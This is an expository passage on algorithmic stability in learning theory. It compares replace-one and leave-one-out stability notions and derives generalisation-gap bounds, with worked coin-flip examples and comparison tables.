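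Averaging over i in the definition fixes the problem. For "predict z_1", the average is 1/(2n), which is the correct mean gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define average stability this way because they do not assume symmetry, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also averages over the examples. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) gets the same effect by deleting an example chosen uniformly at random. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) also averages over the deleted example, and notes that a condition on a single example follows if the data are exchangeable and the algorithm is symmetric.

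The average change in loss from removing one example can be small even when one example has a large effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with data in [0, 1] and a loss of 1 if h = z and 0 otherwise. The algorithm returns z_1 if that value occurs only once in the sample, and otherwise returns 2, which never incurs a loss. Under a continuous distribution, removing z_1 changes the loss at z_1 from 1 to 0, while removing any other example changes nothing. The average change is 1/n and the largest is 1. The algorithm is still universally consistent, so requiring a small change for every removed example would exclude an algorithm that learns.

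### Making an algorithm symmetric

Any algorithm becomes symmetric in distribution if it first shuffles its sample. Let A′(S) = A(πS), where πS is the sample S in a uniformly random order. If S is an independent sample from D, so is πS. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) uses this fact in a stability proof. Shuffling also does not change the empirical risk of any hypothesis. So the expected risk, the empirical risk and the gap between them have the same joint distribution for A′ as for A, and every guarantee about their means or tail probabilities for A also holds for A′.

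The drawback of shuffling is that the output becomes random. The rule "predict z_1" becomes "predict a randomly chosen flip", whose expected loss is ½ − 1/(2n) on every training example. Replacing one flip could change the original rule's loss by as much as 1, but it changes the new rule's loss, averaged over the shuffle, by at most 1/n.

If H is convex and the loss is convex in h, the algorithm can return the mean of its random hypotheses instead of drawing one. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of this mean on any example is at most the average loss of the random hypotheses. Shuffling and averaging turn "predict z_1" into "predict the sample mean", because the mean of a randomly chosen flip is the sample mean. For ten flips, this lowers the mean expected risk from 0.5 to 0.275.

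Shuffling does not make every algorithm stable. Majority vote is already symmetric, and changing one coin flip can still reverse its prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore run A on a random subsample of k = ⌊√n⌋ examples. Their Lemma 24 treats the result as a distribution over the outputs of A on all such subsamples. If A depends on order, the subsample needs shuffling as well. Otherwise, with four flips and subsamples of two, "predict the first flip" would return z_1 half the time and would never return z_4.

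Subsampling makes any algorithm stable. A given example enters the subsample with probability k/n, so replacing it changes the expected loss at any point by at most M·k/n ≤ M/√n. The lemma also shows that the new algorithm generalises under every distribution, with a mean absolute gap of at most 4M/√n.

If A is universally consistent, the new algorithm is also always an AERM. To prove this, we treat the sample S as the unknown distribution and draw k examples from it with replacement. Under this distribution, the expected risk of h is R_S(h) and the lowest achievable risk is inf R_S. Since A is consistent under every distribution, the average slack is at most A's excess-risk rate at sample size k. The draws contain no repeats with probability at least ½, and in that case they form a random subsample of S. Conditioning on there being no repeats at most doubles the average slack.

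Each run of A in this construction uses only √n examples, so with 10,000 examples the construction has the same guarantee on excess risk as A has with 100. For the sample mean of a fair coin, this raises the mean excess risk from 0.000025 to 0.0025.

### Proofs that do not need symmetry

Fixing the seed of a randomised algorithm gives a deterministic one, and this is usually not symmetric. If the seed selects positions 2, 5 and 9 for a subsample, exchanging examples 5 and 6 changes what the algorithm trains on. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, needed bounds for each fixed seed, so they reworked the proofs of Bousquet and Elisseeff without the symmetry assumption. For any deterministic algorithm they obtain

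E G(S)² ≤ 2M²/n + (12M/n) · Σ_i E|ℓ(A(S), z_i) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i)|

The sum over i stays in the bound. For "predict z_1", the first term of the sum is ½ and the others are 0, so the bound is 8/n. This is loose, since the exact value is 1/(4n), but it has the right rate.

The proof uses the approximate symmetry of a stable algorithm instead of exact symmetry. We can exchange examples z_i and z_j by putting a fresh example in position i, then z_i in position j, then z_j in position i. Each step replaces one example, so if a replacement has little effect on the expected loss, the exchange also has little effect.

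Averaging over the seed and applying Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound for randomised algorithms. Suppose that, for each i, replacing example i changes the loss at z_i by at most β on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the seed, the gap is at most

√((2M² + 12Mnβ)/(δn))

For deterministic symmetric algorithms, the corresponding bound is √((M² + 12Mnβ)/(2δn)). Dropping the symmetry assumption therefore increases the bound by a factor between √2 and 2. With M = 1, n = 10,000, β = 1/n and δ = 0.05, it rises from 0.114 to 0.167. Elisseeff and colleagues remark that the constants could be improved, so part of this increase may come from the proof.

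### Are deterministic symmetric rules enough?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that every learnable problem has a deterministic, stable AERM that learns it. Their construction runs a consistent algorithm on the first √n examples, so it depends on the order of the data. Choosing the subsample at random makes the algorithm symmetric but no longer deterministic. In 2010 they left open whether a single rule could be deterministic, symmetric and stable, and guessed that symmetric rules should be enough because the examples are independent and identically distributed. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) still states the characterisation with a randomised algorithm. The question does not seem to have a published answer, but the coin example provides one.

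The stability notion in the question is uniform replace-one stability. It requires that, for every sample, every choice of replacements and every test point z,

(1/n) · Σ_i |ℓ(A(S^(i)), z) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ ε_n, with ε_n → 0

Let the hypotheses be 0 and 1, with loss 1 for a wrong prediction. A deterministic symmetric rule depends only on the number of heads. Unless it is constant on samples of size n, its prediction changes between some count q and q + 1. On a sample with q heads, turning any of the n − q tails into a head flips the prediction, so the average change in loss can be (n − q)/n. On a sample with q + 1 heads, turning any head into a tail flips it back, so the average change can be (q + 1)/n. The two fractions sum to more than 1, so at least one exceeds ½.

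A deterministic symmetric rule with this kind of stability must therefore be constant at every large n, and a constant rule cannot learn which way a coin is biased. The majority vote of the first √n flips can learn this, with an average change of at most 1/√n, so the answer to the 2010 question is no. The intuition about independent examples does not help, because the stability condition must hold for every sample, however improbable.

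If the rule only has to learn, symmetry costs nothing essential. Take any universally consistent algorithm A and let k = ⌊√n⌋. Run A on every ordered selection of k examples, score each output by its average loss on the n − k examples left out, and return the output with the lowest score. Ties go to the selection that comes first in some fixed ordering of possible examples, such as numerical order. This rule is deterministic and symmetric. There are at most n^k selections, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

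M·√((k·log n + log(2/δ))/(2(n − k)))

of the corresponding expected risk. This tends to zero, because k·log n grows more slowly than n. The returned hypothesis is then almost as good as the output of A on the first k examples, whose mean excess risk tends to zero as well.

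## Replace-one stability and the expected gap

Suppose an algorithm has trained on S, and a fresh example z_i′ then takes the place of z_i. The loss at z_i′ usually falls, because the algorithm can now fit that example. Averaged over samples and over i, the fall is exactly the mean generalisation gap:

E G(S) = (1/n) · Σ_i E[ℓ(A(S), z_i′) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i′)]

This identity holds for every algorithm and every n, provided the expectations exist. It doesn't require the loss to be bounded or the algorithm to minimise anything. A bound on the effect of one replacement therefore gives a bound on the expected gap.

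### The identity line by line

1. The fresh example z_i′ has distribution D and is independent of S, so its expected loss under A(S) is the mean expected risk: E R(A(S)) = E ℓ(A(S), z_i′). This is true for each i, so it is also true of the average over i.
2. By definition, the mean empirical risk is E R_S(A(S)) = (1/n) · Σ_i E ℓ(A(S), z_i).
3. Now exchange the names z_i and z_i′. The n + 1 examples z_1, …, z_n, z_i′ are independent draws from one distribution, so the exchange leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It turns S into S^(i) and the test point z_i into z_i′. Hence E ℓ(A(S), z_i) = E ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i′).
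4. Substituting line 3 into line 2 and subtracting the result from line 1 gives the identity.

The renaming in line 3 is the main tool of the subject. *Applications of Empirical Processes in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, 2006) cites Rogers and Wagner for it and uses it in nearly every proof about stability.

Line 3 also requires S and S^(i) to have the same size, so that both sides of the equation describe the algorithm trained on n examples. Removing z_i instead of replacing it would involve the algorithm's behaviour on n − 1 examples, which can be different.

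The derivation does not assume that the algorithm is symmetric. If it is, each of the n terms equals the expected gap, and Bousquet and Elisseeff use this single-term form.

For the fair coin and the sample mean, replacing z_i with z_i′ changes nothing half the time, because the two values are equal. Otherwise the sample mean moves by 1/n towards z_i′. If u is the distance between z̄ and z_i′ before the move, the loss at z_i′ falls from u² to (u − 1/n)², a drop of 2u/n − 1/n². At n = 10 the average of u in these cases is 0.55, so the average drop is 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.1. Since the values differ only half the time, the overall average drop is 0.05, which equals the mean gap calculated directly earlier.

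The same check works for the sample mean of any random number with variance σ². The expected squared distance from z̄ to z_i′ is σ²(1 + 1/n) before the replacement and σ²(1 − 1/n) after it. The difference is 2σ²/n, which for a fair coin (σ² = ¼) is again 0.05 at n = 10.

### What happens without independent, identical draws

Suppose we flip a fair coin once and a faulty recorder writes the result down ten times. Each entry is distributed as a fair flip, but the entries are not independent. The sample mean equals the recorded flip, so the empirical risk is 0, the expected risk is ½ and the gap is ½. The right-hand side of the identity is only 0.095. Replacing one of the ten entries with a fresh flip that differs from the recorded one moves the prediction by 0.1, which lowers the loss at the fresh flip from 1 to 0.81. Fresh flips differ half the time, so the average drop is half of 0.19.

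The derivation fails at line 3. Before the exchange, z_i belongs to a sample of ten identical entries, but afterwards z_i′ differs from the other nine entries in its sample, which are all identical.

The two numbers are again 0.5 and 0.095 if the ten training flips are independent but come from a coin that always lands heads, while future flips come from a fair coin. In both cases, replacing one flip changes the sample mean only slightly, yet the gap is large. Stability is a property of the algorithm, and it bounds the gap only when combined with an assumption about the data.

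Line 3 requires only that the draws be exchangeable, rather than independent. For draws without replacement from a finite pool, the right-hand side therefore still equals the mean loss on the next draw minus the mean training loss. But the next draw then depends on the sample, so its mean loss is not the expected risk under D.

### Four notions of replace-one stability

Write c_i(z) for the drop in loss at a point z when z_i′ replaces z_i:

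c_i(z) = ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z)

The identity then reads E G(S) = (1/n) · Σ_i E c_i(z_i′). The replace-one notions of stability all require c_i to be small, and they differ in what they average over. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- **Average replace-one stability**: |(1/n) · Σ_i E c_i(z_i′)| ≤ ε
- **Cross-validation stability**: (1/n) · Σ_i E|c_i(z_i′)| ≤ ε
- **Uniform replace-one stability**: (1/n) · Σ_i |c_i(z)| ≤ ε for every sample, every choice of replacements and every test point z
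- **Uniform stability**: |c_i(z)| ≤ β for every sample, every i, every replacement and every test point z

By the identity, average replace-one stability is equivalent to a small mean gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that an algorithm generalises on average at a given rate if and only if it has average replace-one stability at the same rate.

Cross-validation stability compares the loss at a point held out of training with the loss at the same point after training on it. It takes the expectation of the absolute difference, so increases and decreases in the loss can no longer cancel. Rakhlin and colleagues take the name from Kutin and Niyogi and define the property for a single index because their algorithms are symmetric.

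The strongest bounds rely on uniform stability. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) use the replacement form above in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability by removing an example. A constant β under their definition implies a replacement constant of at most 2β, because replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the replacement form "strongly-uniform-RO" stability. For randomised algorithms, they use the loss averaged over the random seed in all these definitions.

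Each notion implies the weaker ones with the same constant. An average over i is at most the largest term, so uniform stability implies uniform replace-one stability. Moving the absolute value outside an expectation cannot increase the result, so cross-validation stability implies average replace-one stability.

Uniform replace-one stability uses one test point for all n replacements, while cross-validation stability uses a separate point z_i′ for each, so deriving the second from the first takes slightly more care. Because the uniform notion allows any replacements, we can let one fresh example z′ replace each z_i in turn and also serve as the test point. The average of |c_i(z′)| over i is then at most ε for every S and z′. Each term involves only S and one fresh example, so using a separate z_i′ for each i doesn't change its expectation.

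For the sample mean, uniform stability follows from factoring a difference of squares. If one replacement moves the prediction from a to b, then

|(a − z)² − (b − z)²| = |a − b| · |a + b − 2z| ≤ (1/n) · 2

So β is at most 2/n. Its exact value is 2/n − 1/n², or 0.19 at n = 10. This worst case occurs when one head in a sample of ten heads becomes a tail and the loss is measured at tails. The mean gap cannot exceed β, but for a fair coin at n = 10 it is only 0.05. The larger value β bounds the mean gap for every distribution on [0, 1], including every coin.

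The requirement is severe for classification with the 0–1 loss. There c_i(z) can only be −1, 0 or 1, so if β is below 1, every change must be zero. Since n replacements can turn any sample into any other, the loss at each point must then be the same whatever the training sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by studying classifiers that return a real-valued score f(x) and predict its sign. Their loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to some margin γ. If replacing one example changes every score by at most β, it changes this loss by at most β/γ.

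### When the mean gap is small and the gap is not

None of the implications can be reversed. The rule "predict z_1" has uniform replace-one stability, because only one of the n replacements has any effect, but its β is 1. Majority vote shows the difference between cross-validation stability and the uniform notions. With 101 fair flips, a replacement changes the vote only if the other 100 flips split evenly (probability 0.08) and the new flip differs from the old one (probability 1/2), so the cross-validation stability is 0.04. But on a sample with 51 heads, changing any head to a tail reverses the vote, so the average change can be as large as 51/101.

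The most important failure is at the bottom of the hierarchy. In the earlier problem with uniform inputs and label 1, the memorising rule has a gap of 1. The inverted rule returns the function that is 0 at the training inputs and 1 elsewhere. It is wrong on all the training data and almost surely right on new data, so its gap is −1. A third algorithm uses the memorising rule if the training inputs average more than ½ and the inverted rule otherwise.

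This algorithm is deterministic and symmetric. Each case has probability ½, so the mean gap is 0 for every n, and the algorithm has perfect average replace-one stability. Yet the gap is 1 or −1 on almost every sample, so the training loss is off by the largest possible amount, too low on some samples and too high on others. The algorithm is not cross-validation stable, because one replacement rarely moves the average across ½, so the loss at the new example almost always changes by 1, either up or down.

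The table gives the four quantities for n = 101. The first three rows use a fair coin and squared loss, with the vote predicting 0 or 1.

| Algorithm | Average | Cross-validation | Uniform replace-one | Uniform (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Predict z_1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Memorise or invert | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

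The gap is large and negative, as with the inverted rule, only when the hypothesis does much worse on the training data than on new data. An almost-minimiser of the empirical risk rarely returns such a hypothesis, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that for these algorithms a small mean gap implies a small typical gap. Other algorithms need a stronger condition, and cross-validation stability is enough.

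### A bound on the squared gap

Positive and negative gaps cannot cancel once we square them. Let β_cv be the cross-validation stability of A, meaning the smallest ε for which the definition holds. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that if A is symmetric and the loss lies between 0 and M, then

E G(S)² ≤ 6M·β_cv + M²/n

Bousquet and Elisseeff had already proved a version with smaller constants, but the later proof is easier to follow. It begins by expanding the square. Write R for R(A(S)), R_S for R_S(A(S)) and ℓ_i for the training loss ℓ(A(S), z_i). Then

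E G(S)² = E R² − 2·E[R·R_S] + E R_S²

The last term is an average of n² products ℓ_i·ℓ_j. The n squares contribute at most M²/n. By symmetry the remaining products all have the same mean, so together they contribute at most E[ℓ_1·ℓ_2]. Symmetry also gives E[R·R_S] = E[R·ℓ_2]. Therefore

E G(S)² ≤ (E R² − E[R·ℓ_2]) + (E[ℓ_1·ℓ_2] − E[R·ℓ_2]) + M²/n

It remains to show that each bracket is at most 3M·β_cv.

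For E R² − E[R·ℓ_2], take two fresh examples u and v, and let L(b; z) be the loss at z after training on S with b in the second position. Since u and v are independent of each other and of S, the product of the losses at u and v has mean E R². The bracket is therefore

E[L(z_2; u)·L(z_2; v)] − E[L(z_2; u)·L(z_2; z_2)]

As it stands, this compares the loss at v with the loss at z_2. Those are different examples, and stability does not limit how much the losses at two different examples can differ. Exchanging the names z_2 and v in the first product solves the problem. The product becomes L(v; u)·L(v; z_2), its expectation stays the same, and both products now involve the losses at u and z_2. Only the training sample differs: it contains v in one case and z_2 in the other. Adding and subtracting intermediate terms splits the difference into three parts:

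[L(v; u) − L(u; u)] · L(v; z_2)

\+ [L(u; u) − L(z_2; u)] · L(v; z_2)

\+ [L(v; z_2) − L(z_2; z_2)] · L(z_2; u)

If we multiply out, everything cancels except the two products we started with. Each square bracket is the difference between the loss at an example when that example is in the training sample and the loss at the same example when an independent one replaces it. The mean absolute value of this difference is β_cv. The factor outside the bracket lies between 0 and M, so each line has expectation at most M·β_cv, and the sum of the three lines has expectation at most 3M·β_cv.

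The intermediate sample containing u is essential because going straight from L(v; u) to L(z_2; u) would compare losses at a point in neither training sample, and cross-validation stability does not directly measure that change.

We bound E[ℓ_1·ℓ_2] − E[R·ℓ_2] in the same way, by renaming z_1 and u, but one of the resulting differences compares the loss at z_2 for two samples that both contain z_2, one starting u, z_2 and the other z_1, z_2. The sample that starts z_1, u connects them. Replacing z_2 with u in the sample that starts z_1, z_2 produces it. Replacing z_2 with z_1 in the sample that starts u, z_2 produces the same examples in a different order, which makes no difference to a symmetric algorithm. Both steps replace the test point z_2, so each contributes at most M·β_cv to the bound, and the third part of this bracket contributes the same again.

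Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain 3M·β_cv + M²/(2n), half as much, by pairing the six parts before bounding them. Each pair contains the same change in loss with opposite signs, multiplied by two different losses. The pair therefore sums to that change times the difference between the two losses, and this difference is still at most M in absolute value.

### How much of the bound is necessary

The term in M²/n remains even for an algorithm that ignores its data. If the algorithm always predicts 1 for a fair coin, then β_cv = 0 and the gap is z̄ − ½, whose mean square is 1/(4n). With M = 1, Rakhlin and colleagues' bound is four times this value, and Bousquet and Elisseeff's is twice it.

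The term in β_cv cannot be improved by more than a constant factor either. Consider again the uniform inputs with label 1, and an algorithm that memorises if the average training input exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns the constant function 1. We choose the threshold so that the algorithm memorises with probability p. The gap is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is p. Before a fresh example joins the sample, the loss at that example is 1 if the algorithm memorised and 0 if not. After it joins, the loss is 0 in either case. So β_cv is also p, and the mean squared gap equals M·β_cv.

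Uniform stability rules out such an algorithm, whose β is 1, and so allows a better bound. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen cite a result of Feldman and Vondrák that the mean squared gap is at most a constant times β² + M²/n. The improvement matters most when β is fairly large. If β = 1/√n and M = 1, the bound through β_cv limits the typical gap only to order n^(−1/4), while Feldman and Vondrák's bound limits it to order n^(−1/2). At n = 10,000 these are 0.1 and 0.01, before constants.

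The direct bound tends to zero whenever β_cv does, however slowly, so its assumption is much weaker than the 1/√n condition in the Efron–Stein argument.

### From the mean square to a probability

Chebyshev's inequality converts the result into a statement about individual samples. For any t > 0, P(|G(S)| > t) ≤ E G(S)²/t². Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

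|G(S)| ≤ √((6M·β_cv + M²/n)/δ)

For the sample mean of 10,000 fair coin flips, replacing one flip never raises the loss at the new flip, so β_cv equals the mean gap, 1/(2n) = 0.00005. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 0.0003 + 0.0001 = 0.0004. Dividing by δ and taking the square root gives a bound of √0.008, or about 0.089. Using Bousquet and Elisseeff's constants lowers it to 0.063.

The true gap of the sample mean is far smaller, below 0.0002 on 95% of samples. Part of the discrepancy arises because heads and tails both have a loss of about ¼ when the prediction is close to ½, so there is hardly any of the sampling noise that the M²/n term allows for. Chebyshev's inequality also contributes. For the constant prediction, it gives 0.045, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.014.

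The dependence on δ is a more serious weakness. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the Chebyshev bound by ten, which raises it to 0.89 for the sample mean, close to the trivial limit of 1. The same change multiplies Hoeffding's bound for a fixed hypothesis by only 1.5. Cross-validation stability cannot in general give such slow growth, because the algorithm that memorises with probability p has β_cv = p and a gap of 1 with probability p. Uniform stability allows bounds that grow only with log(1/δ).

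## Leave-one-out stability and how it differs from replacing an example

Replacing a training example takes a fresh draw from D, which somebody with only n examples does not have. Removing an example takes nothing but the sample. We can train on n − 1 examples, measure the loss on the one left out, and repeat this for each example in turn. The average of these n losses is the leave-one-out error:

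R_loo(S) = (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i)

The leave-one-out error is an estimate of the expected risk R(A(S)), computed from one sample. An algorithm is leave-one-out stable if its loss changes little when one training example is removed. The two are related because the estimate uses hypotheses trained on S^\i to assess a hypothesis trained on S, which makes sense only if these hypotheses behave alike. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) observes that many resampling methods, including the jackknife and the bootstrap, rely on such an assumption, often without stating it.

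### An estimate for a slightly smaller sample

Let r_n be the mean expected risk E R(A(S)) on samples of size n. Since z_i is independent of S^\i, each term of the leave-one-out error has mean r_{n−1}, and so

E R_loo(S) = r_{n−1}

Bousquet and Elisseeff state this for symmetric algorithms, but it holds for any algorithm, since each S^\i is an independent sample of size n − 1. The leave-one-out error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected risk for samples of size n − 1, not n. For the sample mean of ten fair coin flips, r_9 = 0.25 + 1/36 = 0.2778 and r_10 = 0.275, so on average the leave-one-out error is too high by 0.0028, while the empirical risk is too low by 0.05.

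An almost unbiased estimate can still be poor on individual samples. Leaving z_i out of the sample mean multiplies the distance between z_i and the prediction by n/(n − 1), which gives

R_loo(S) = (n/(n − 1))² · R_S(A(S))

At n = 10, the leave-one-out error is always 1.235 times the empirical risk. It is 0.309 with five heads, where the expected risk is 0.25, and 0.111 with nine heads, where the expected risk is 0.41. The leave-one-out error is highest on the samples that give the best predictions, so its accuracy as an estimate of the expected risk needs a separate argument.

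### L1 stability bounds the error of the estimate

Bousquet and Elisseeff trace that argument to Rogers and Wagner, who showed in 1978 that the variance of the leave-one-out error is small if removing one example seldom changes the learned function. Devroye and Wagner extended the result in 1979 to other local rules and to potential function rules. The quantity involved is now called L1 stability or hypothesis stability:

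β_1(n) = E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S^\i), z)|, with z a fresh example

For a symmetric algorithm it is the same for every i. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that, if the loss lies between 0 and M,

E[R(A(S)) − R_loo(S)]² ≤ M·(4β_1(n) + 2β_1(n − 1)) + M²/n

The proof expands the square, as in the replacement case. Write L(T; z) for the loss at z after training on T. One of the differences to bound is

E[L(S; u)·L(S; v)] − E[L(S; u)·L(S^\1; z_1)]

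where u and v are fresh. Exchanging the names z_1 and v in the second product turns it into L(S^(1); u)·L(S^\1; v), where S^(1) has v in place of z_1. The test points now match. At u, we get from S to S^(1) by removing z_1 and then adding v, and at v we get from S to S^\1 by removing z_1. That makes three changes of one example, each measured at a point outside both samples, so the difference is at most 3M·β_1(n). The remaining difference contains a product of two leave-one-out losses, whose training samples lack different examples. Connecting those samples takes one more change at size n and two at size n − 1.

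The bound therefore involves two sample sizes. Bousquet and Elisseeff simplify their expressions by replacing β at n − 1 with β at n. Since they assume that β does not increase with n, this replaces the larger value with the smaller, which is not a valid step in deriving an upper bound. If β is of order 1/n, the correction is only a factor of n/(n − 1).

L1 stability is easy to check for the k-nearest-neighbour rule. Removing an example can change the prediction at a fresh input only if the example was one of the k nearest, which by symmetry has probability k/n. Devroye and Wagner proved the sharper bound (4/n)·√(k/(2π)), which grows like √k because removing one of many neighbours changes the vote only when it is close. With k = 25 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0008, and by the theorem the leave-one-out error is then within 0.07 of the expected risk in root mean square, for every distribution.

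Majority vote is a harder case for the leave-one-out error. Let the hypotheses be 0 and 1, with loss 1 for a wrong prediction, and let ties go to 0. The probability that 100 fair flips split evenly is

C(100, 50)/2^100 ≈ 0.0796

On a tied sample, removing any flip leaves a majority of the opposite outcome, so the majority vote always mispredicts the left-out flip. The leave-one-out error is therefore 1, while the expected risk is ½. Removal changes the vote only if the sample is tied and the removed flip is a tail, so β_1(100) is half the probability of a tie, or 0.0796/2 = 0.0398.

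The mean squared error of the estimate is 0.022, and tied samples contribute nearly 90% of it. The theorem's bound is 0.25, which is loose by a factor of eleven here, but its dependence on β_1 is of the right order because tied samples alone contribute β_1/2 at every even n.

### Why removal does not bound the gap by itself

L1 stability does not constrain the empirical risk. Removing an example from the memorising rule's sample changes the learned function at a single input, and a fresh draw almost surely differs from that input. So β_1 = 0, and the leave-one-out error and the expected risk are both 1. But the empirical risk is 0, so the gap between it and the expected risk is 1.

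The nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 does something similar in practice. Each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so the empirical risk is 0 even if the labels are coin flips. In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, Kutin and Niyogi (2002) combine the two rules into one that copies the label of the nearest training input if that input is very close, and otherwise answers +1. One example hardly affects this rule's expected risk, yet its generalisation gap approaches the error rate of always answering +1.

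To bound the gap we need to measure the change at the removed example itself:

β_rem(n) = E|ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i) − ℓ(A(S), z_i)|

Bousquet and Elisseeff call this pointwise hypothesis stability, and Rakhlin and colleagues call it the removal version of cross-validation stability. For the memorising rule it is 1, which correctly indicates that the rule generalises poorly.

Removal breaks the swap behind the replace-one identity, because S^\i has only n − 1 examples. Averaging the signed change gives

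(1/n) · Σ_i E[ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i) − ℓ(A(S), z_i)] = E G(S) + (r_{n−1} − r_n)

The last bracket is the change in expected risk from training on one example fewer. For the sample mean of ten fair flips, the left side is 0.2778 − 0.225 = 0.0528, while the true mean gap is 0.05. The difference of 0.0028 is r_9 − r_10. For a consistent algorithm, r_{n−1} and r_n both tend to R*, so the bracket tends to zero as n grows.

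In general it need not vanish. An example, again with uniform inputs and label 1, is an algorithm that uses the memorising rule when trained on an even number of examples and the inverted rule when trained on an odd number. The inverted rule is wrong on its training inputs and right everywhere else. If n is even, the algorithm has loss 0 at x_i after training on S. Removing x_i leaves an odd number of examples, so the algorithm uses the inverted rule, and the loss at x_i is again 0 because x_i is no longer a training input. If n is odd, both losses are 1. So β_rem = 0 for every n, while the gap is 1 for even n and −1 for odd n.

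### Two further conditions

Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Learning theory*, kept removal and added conditions that exclude such cases. Removal suits ERM, since removing an example can never lower an exact minimiser's loss at that example. The first added condition limits the change in expected risk, and the second limits the change in empirical risk:

β_exp(n)² = E[R(A(S)) − R(A(S^\i))]²

β_emp(n)² = E[R_S(A(S)) − R_{S^\i}(A(S^\i))]²

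The second compares each hypothesis on its own training sample. Rakhlin and colleagues call these properties expected-error stability and empirical-error stability, and their version of the proof shows that for a symmetric algorithm

E G(S)² ≤ M·(2β_rem + 4β_exp + 2β_emp) + M²/n

Their printed statement has β_rem where the version here has 2β_rem, but the terms in the proof add up to 2β_rem. The proof uses β_rem only to replace ℓ(A(S), z_i) with ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i), once in each half of the expanded square. A(S^\i) is trained without z_i, so its loss on z_i can be averaged over z_i wherever the other factor does not depend on z_i. The other two quantities account for the changes between sample sizes n and n − 1.

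If all three quantities tend to zero, so does the typical gap. For the sample mean of 10,000 fair flips, β_rem is 0.00005 and the other two quantities are about a hundred times smaller, so the bound is roughly 0.0002.

The leave-one-out bound needs three conditions, while the replacement bound needs only one. Rakhlin and colleagues remarked in 2004 that neither of the two added conditions is enough without the other. Two artificial rules confirm this, again for uniform inputs with label 1. Let s be the fractional part of the sum of the training inputs.

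The first rule is right on all its training inputs if s < ½ and wrong on all of them otherwise. It is right on a new input x if the fractional part of s + x is below ½, so its expected risk is always ½, while its empirical risk is 0 or 1. If we remove x_i and then test on it, the test adds x_i back to the sum, so the loss at x_i does not change.

The second rule is right on all new inputs if s < ½ and wrong on all of them otherwise. On a training input x_i, it is right if the fractional part of s − x_i is below ½. Its expected risk is therefore 0 or 1, and its empirical risk is close to ½ in large samples. As with the first rule, removing x_i leaves the loss at x_i unchanged.

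| Rule | β_rem | β_exp | β_emp | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First sum rule | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | ½ |
| Second sum rule | 0 | 0.71 | near 0 | near ½ |

Each rule meets two of the three conditions (the second sum rule does so only as n grows) but still has a large gap, so none of the three can be dropped from the theorem.

### Four leave-one-out notions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define four grades of leave-one-out stability, all measured at the removed example. Let d_i = ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i) − ℓ(A(S), z_i). From weakest to strongest, the notions are:

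- **On-average-LOO stability**: |(1/n) · Σ_i E d_i| ≤ ε
- **LOO stability**: (1/n) · Σ_i E|d_i| ≤ ε
- **All-i-LOO stability**: E|d_i| ≤ ε for every i
- **Uniform-LOO stability**: |d_i| ≤ ε for every sample and every i

For symmetric algorithms the second and third coincide, and both mean that β_rem ≤ ε. Even the strongest is weaker than the uniform stability of Bousquet and Elisseeff, which limits the change at every test point, not only at the removed example.

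Each notion is strictly stronger than the one before it. Kutin and Niyogi separate the two strongest with an example that uses the two constant predictors 0 and 1. Majority vote is all-i-LOO stable, because removing an example can change the vote only at or next to a tie, and ties have probability of order 1/√n. At n = 100 the value for a fair coin is 0.0398, the same as β_1, since changing the vote changes the loss at every point by 1.

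No useful rule for this problem is uniform-LOO stable. If ε < 1, removing an example must leave the prediction unchanged, because the loss can change only by 0 or 1. Any two samples S and T that are large enough for the condition to apply can be joined into one. Deleting the examples of T one by one leads to S, and deleting those of S leads to T. No deletion changes the prediction, so A(S) = A(T), and the rule is constant on large samples. Kutin and Niyogi similarly note that ERM over a finite class cannot be uniformly stable under replacement with β tending to zero, unless the algorithm is constant, because some single replacement must switch between two hypotheses.

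LOO stability and all-i-LOO stability differ only for algorithms that treat positions differently. They differ for the rule from the discussion of symmetry, which returns z_1 if that value is unique in the sample and 2 otherwise. Under a continuous distribution, the rule's change averaged over i is 1/n, but its change for i = 1 is 1.

For the weakest pair, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a parity rule like the one in the discussion of almost-minimisers. The rule follows the majority unless the share of heads is within √(log 4/(2n)) of ½, in which case it predicts 0 if the number of heads is even and 1 if it is odd. Within this band, only removing a head changes the prediction. The loss at that head rises from 0 to 1 if the number of heads was odd, and falls from 1 to 0 if it was even. Odd and even counts are about equally likely, so the signed changes cancel.

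At n = 100 the band covers 42 to 58 heads. The table gives the smallest ε for each notion. The first and third rows use fair coin flips, and the second uses a continuous distribution.

| Rule, n = 100 | On-average | LOO | All-i | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Return z_1 if unique, else 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity near a tie | 0.009 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 1 |

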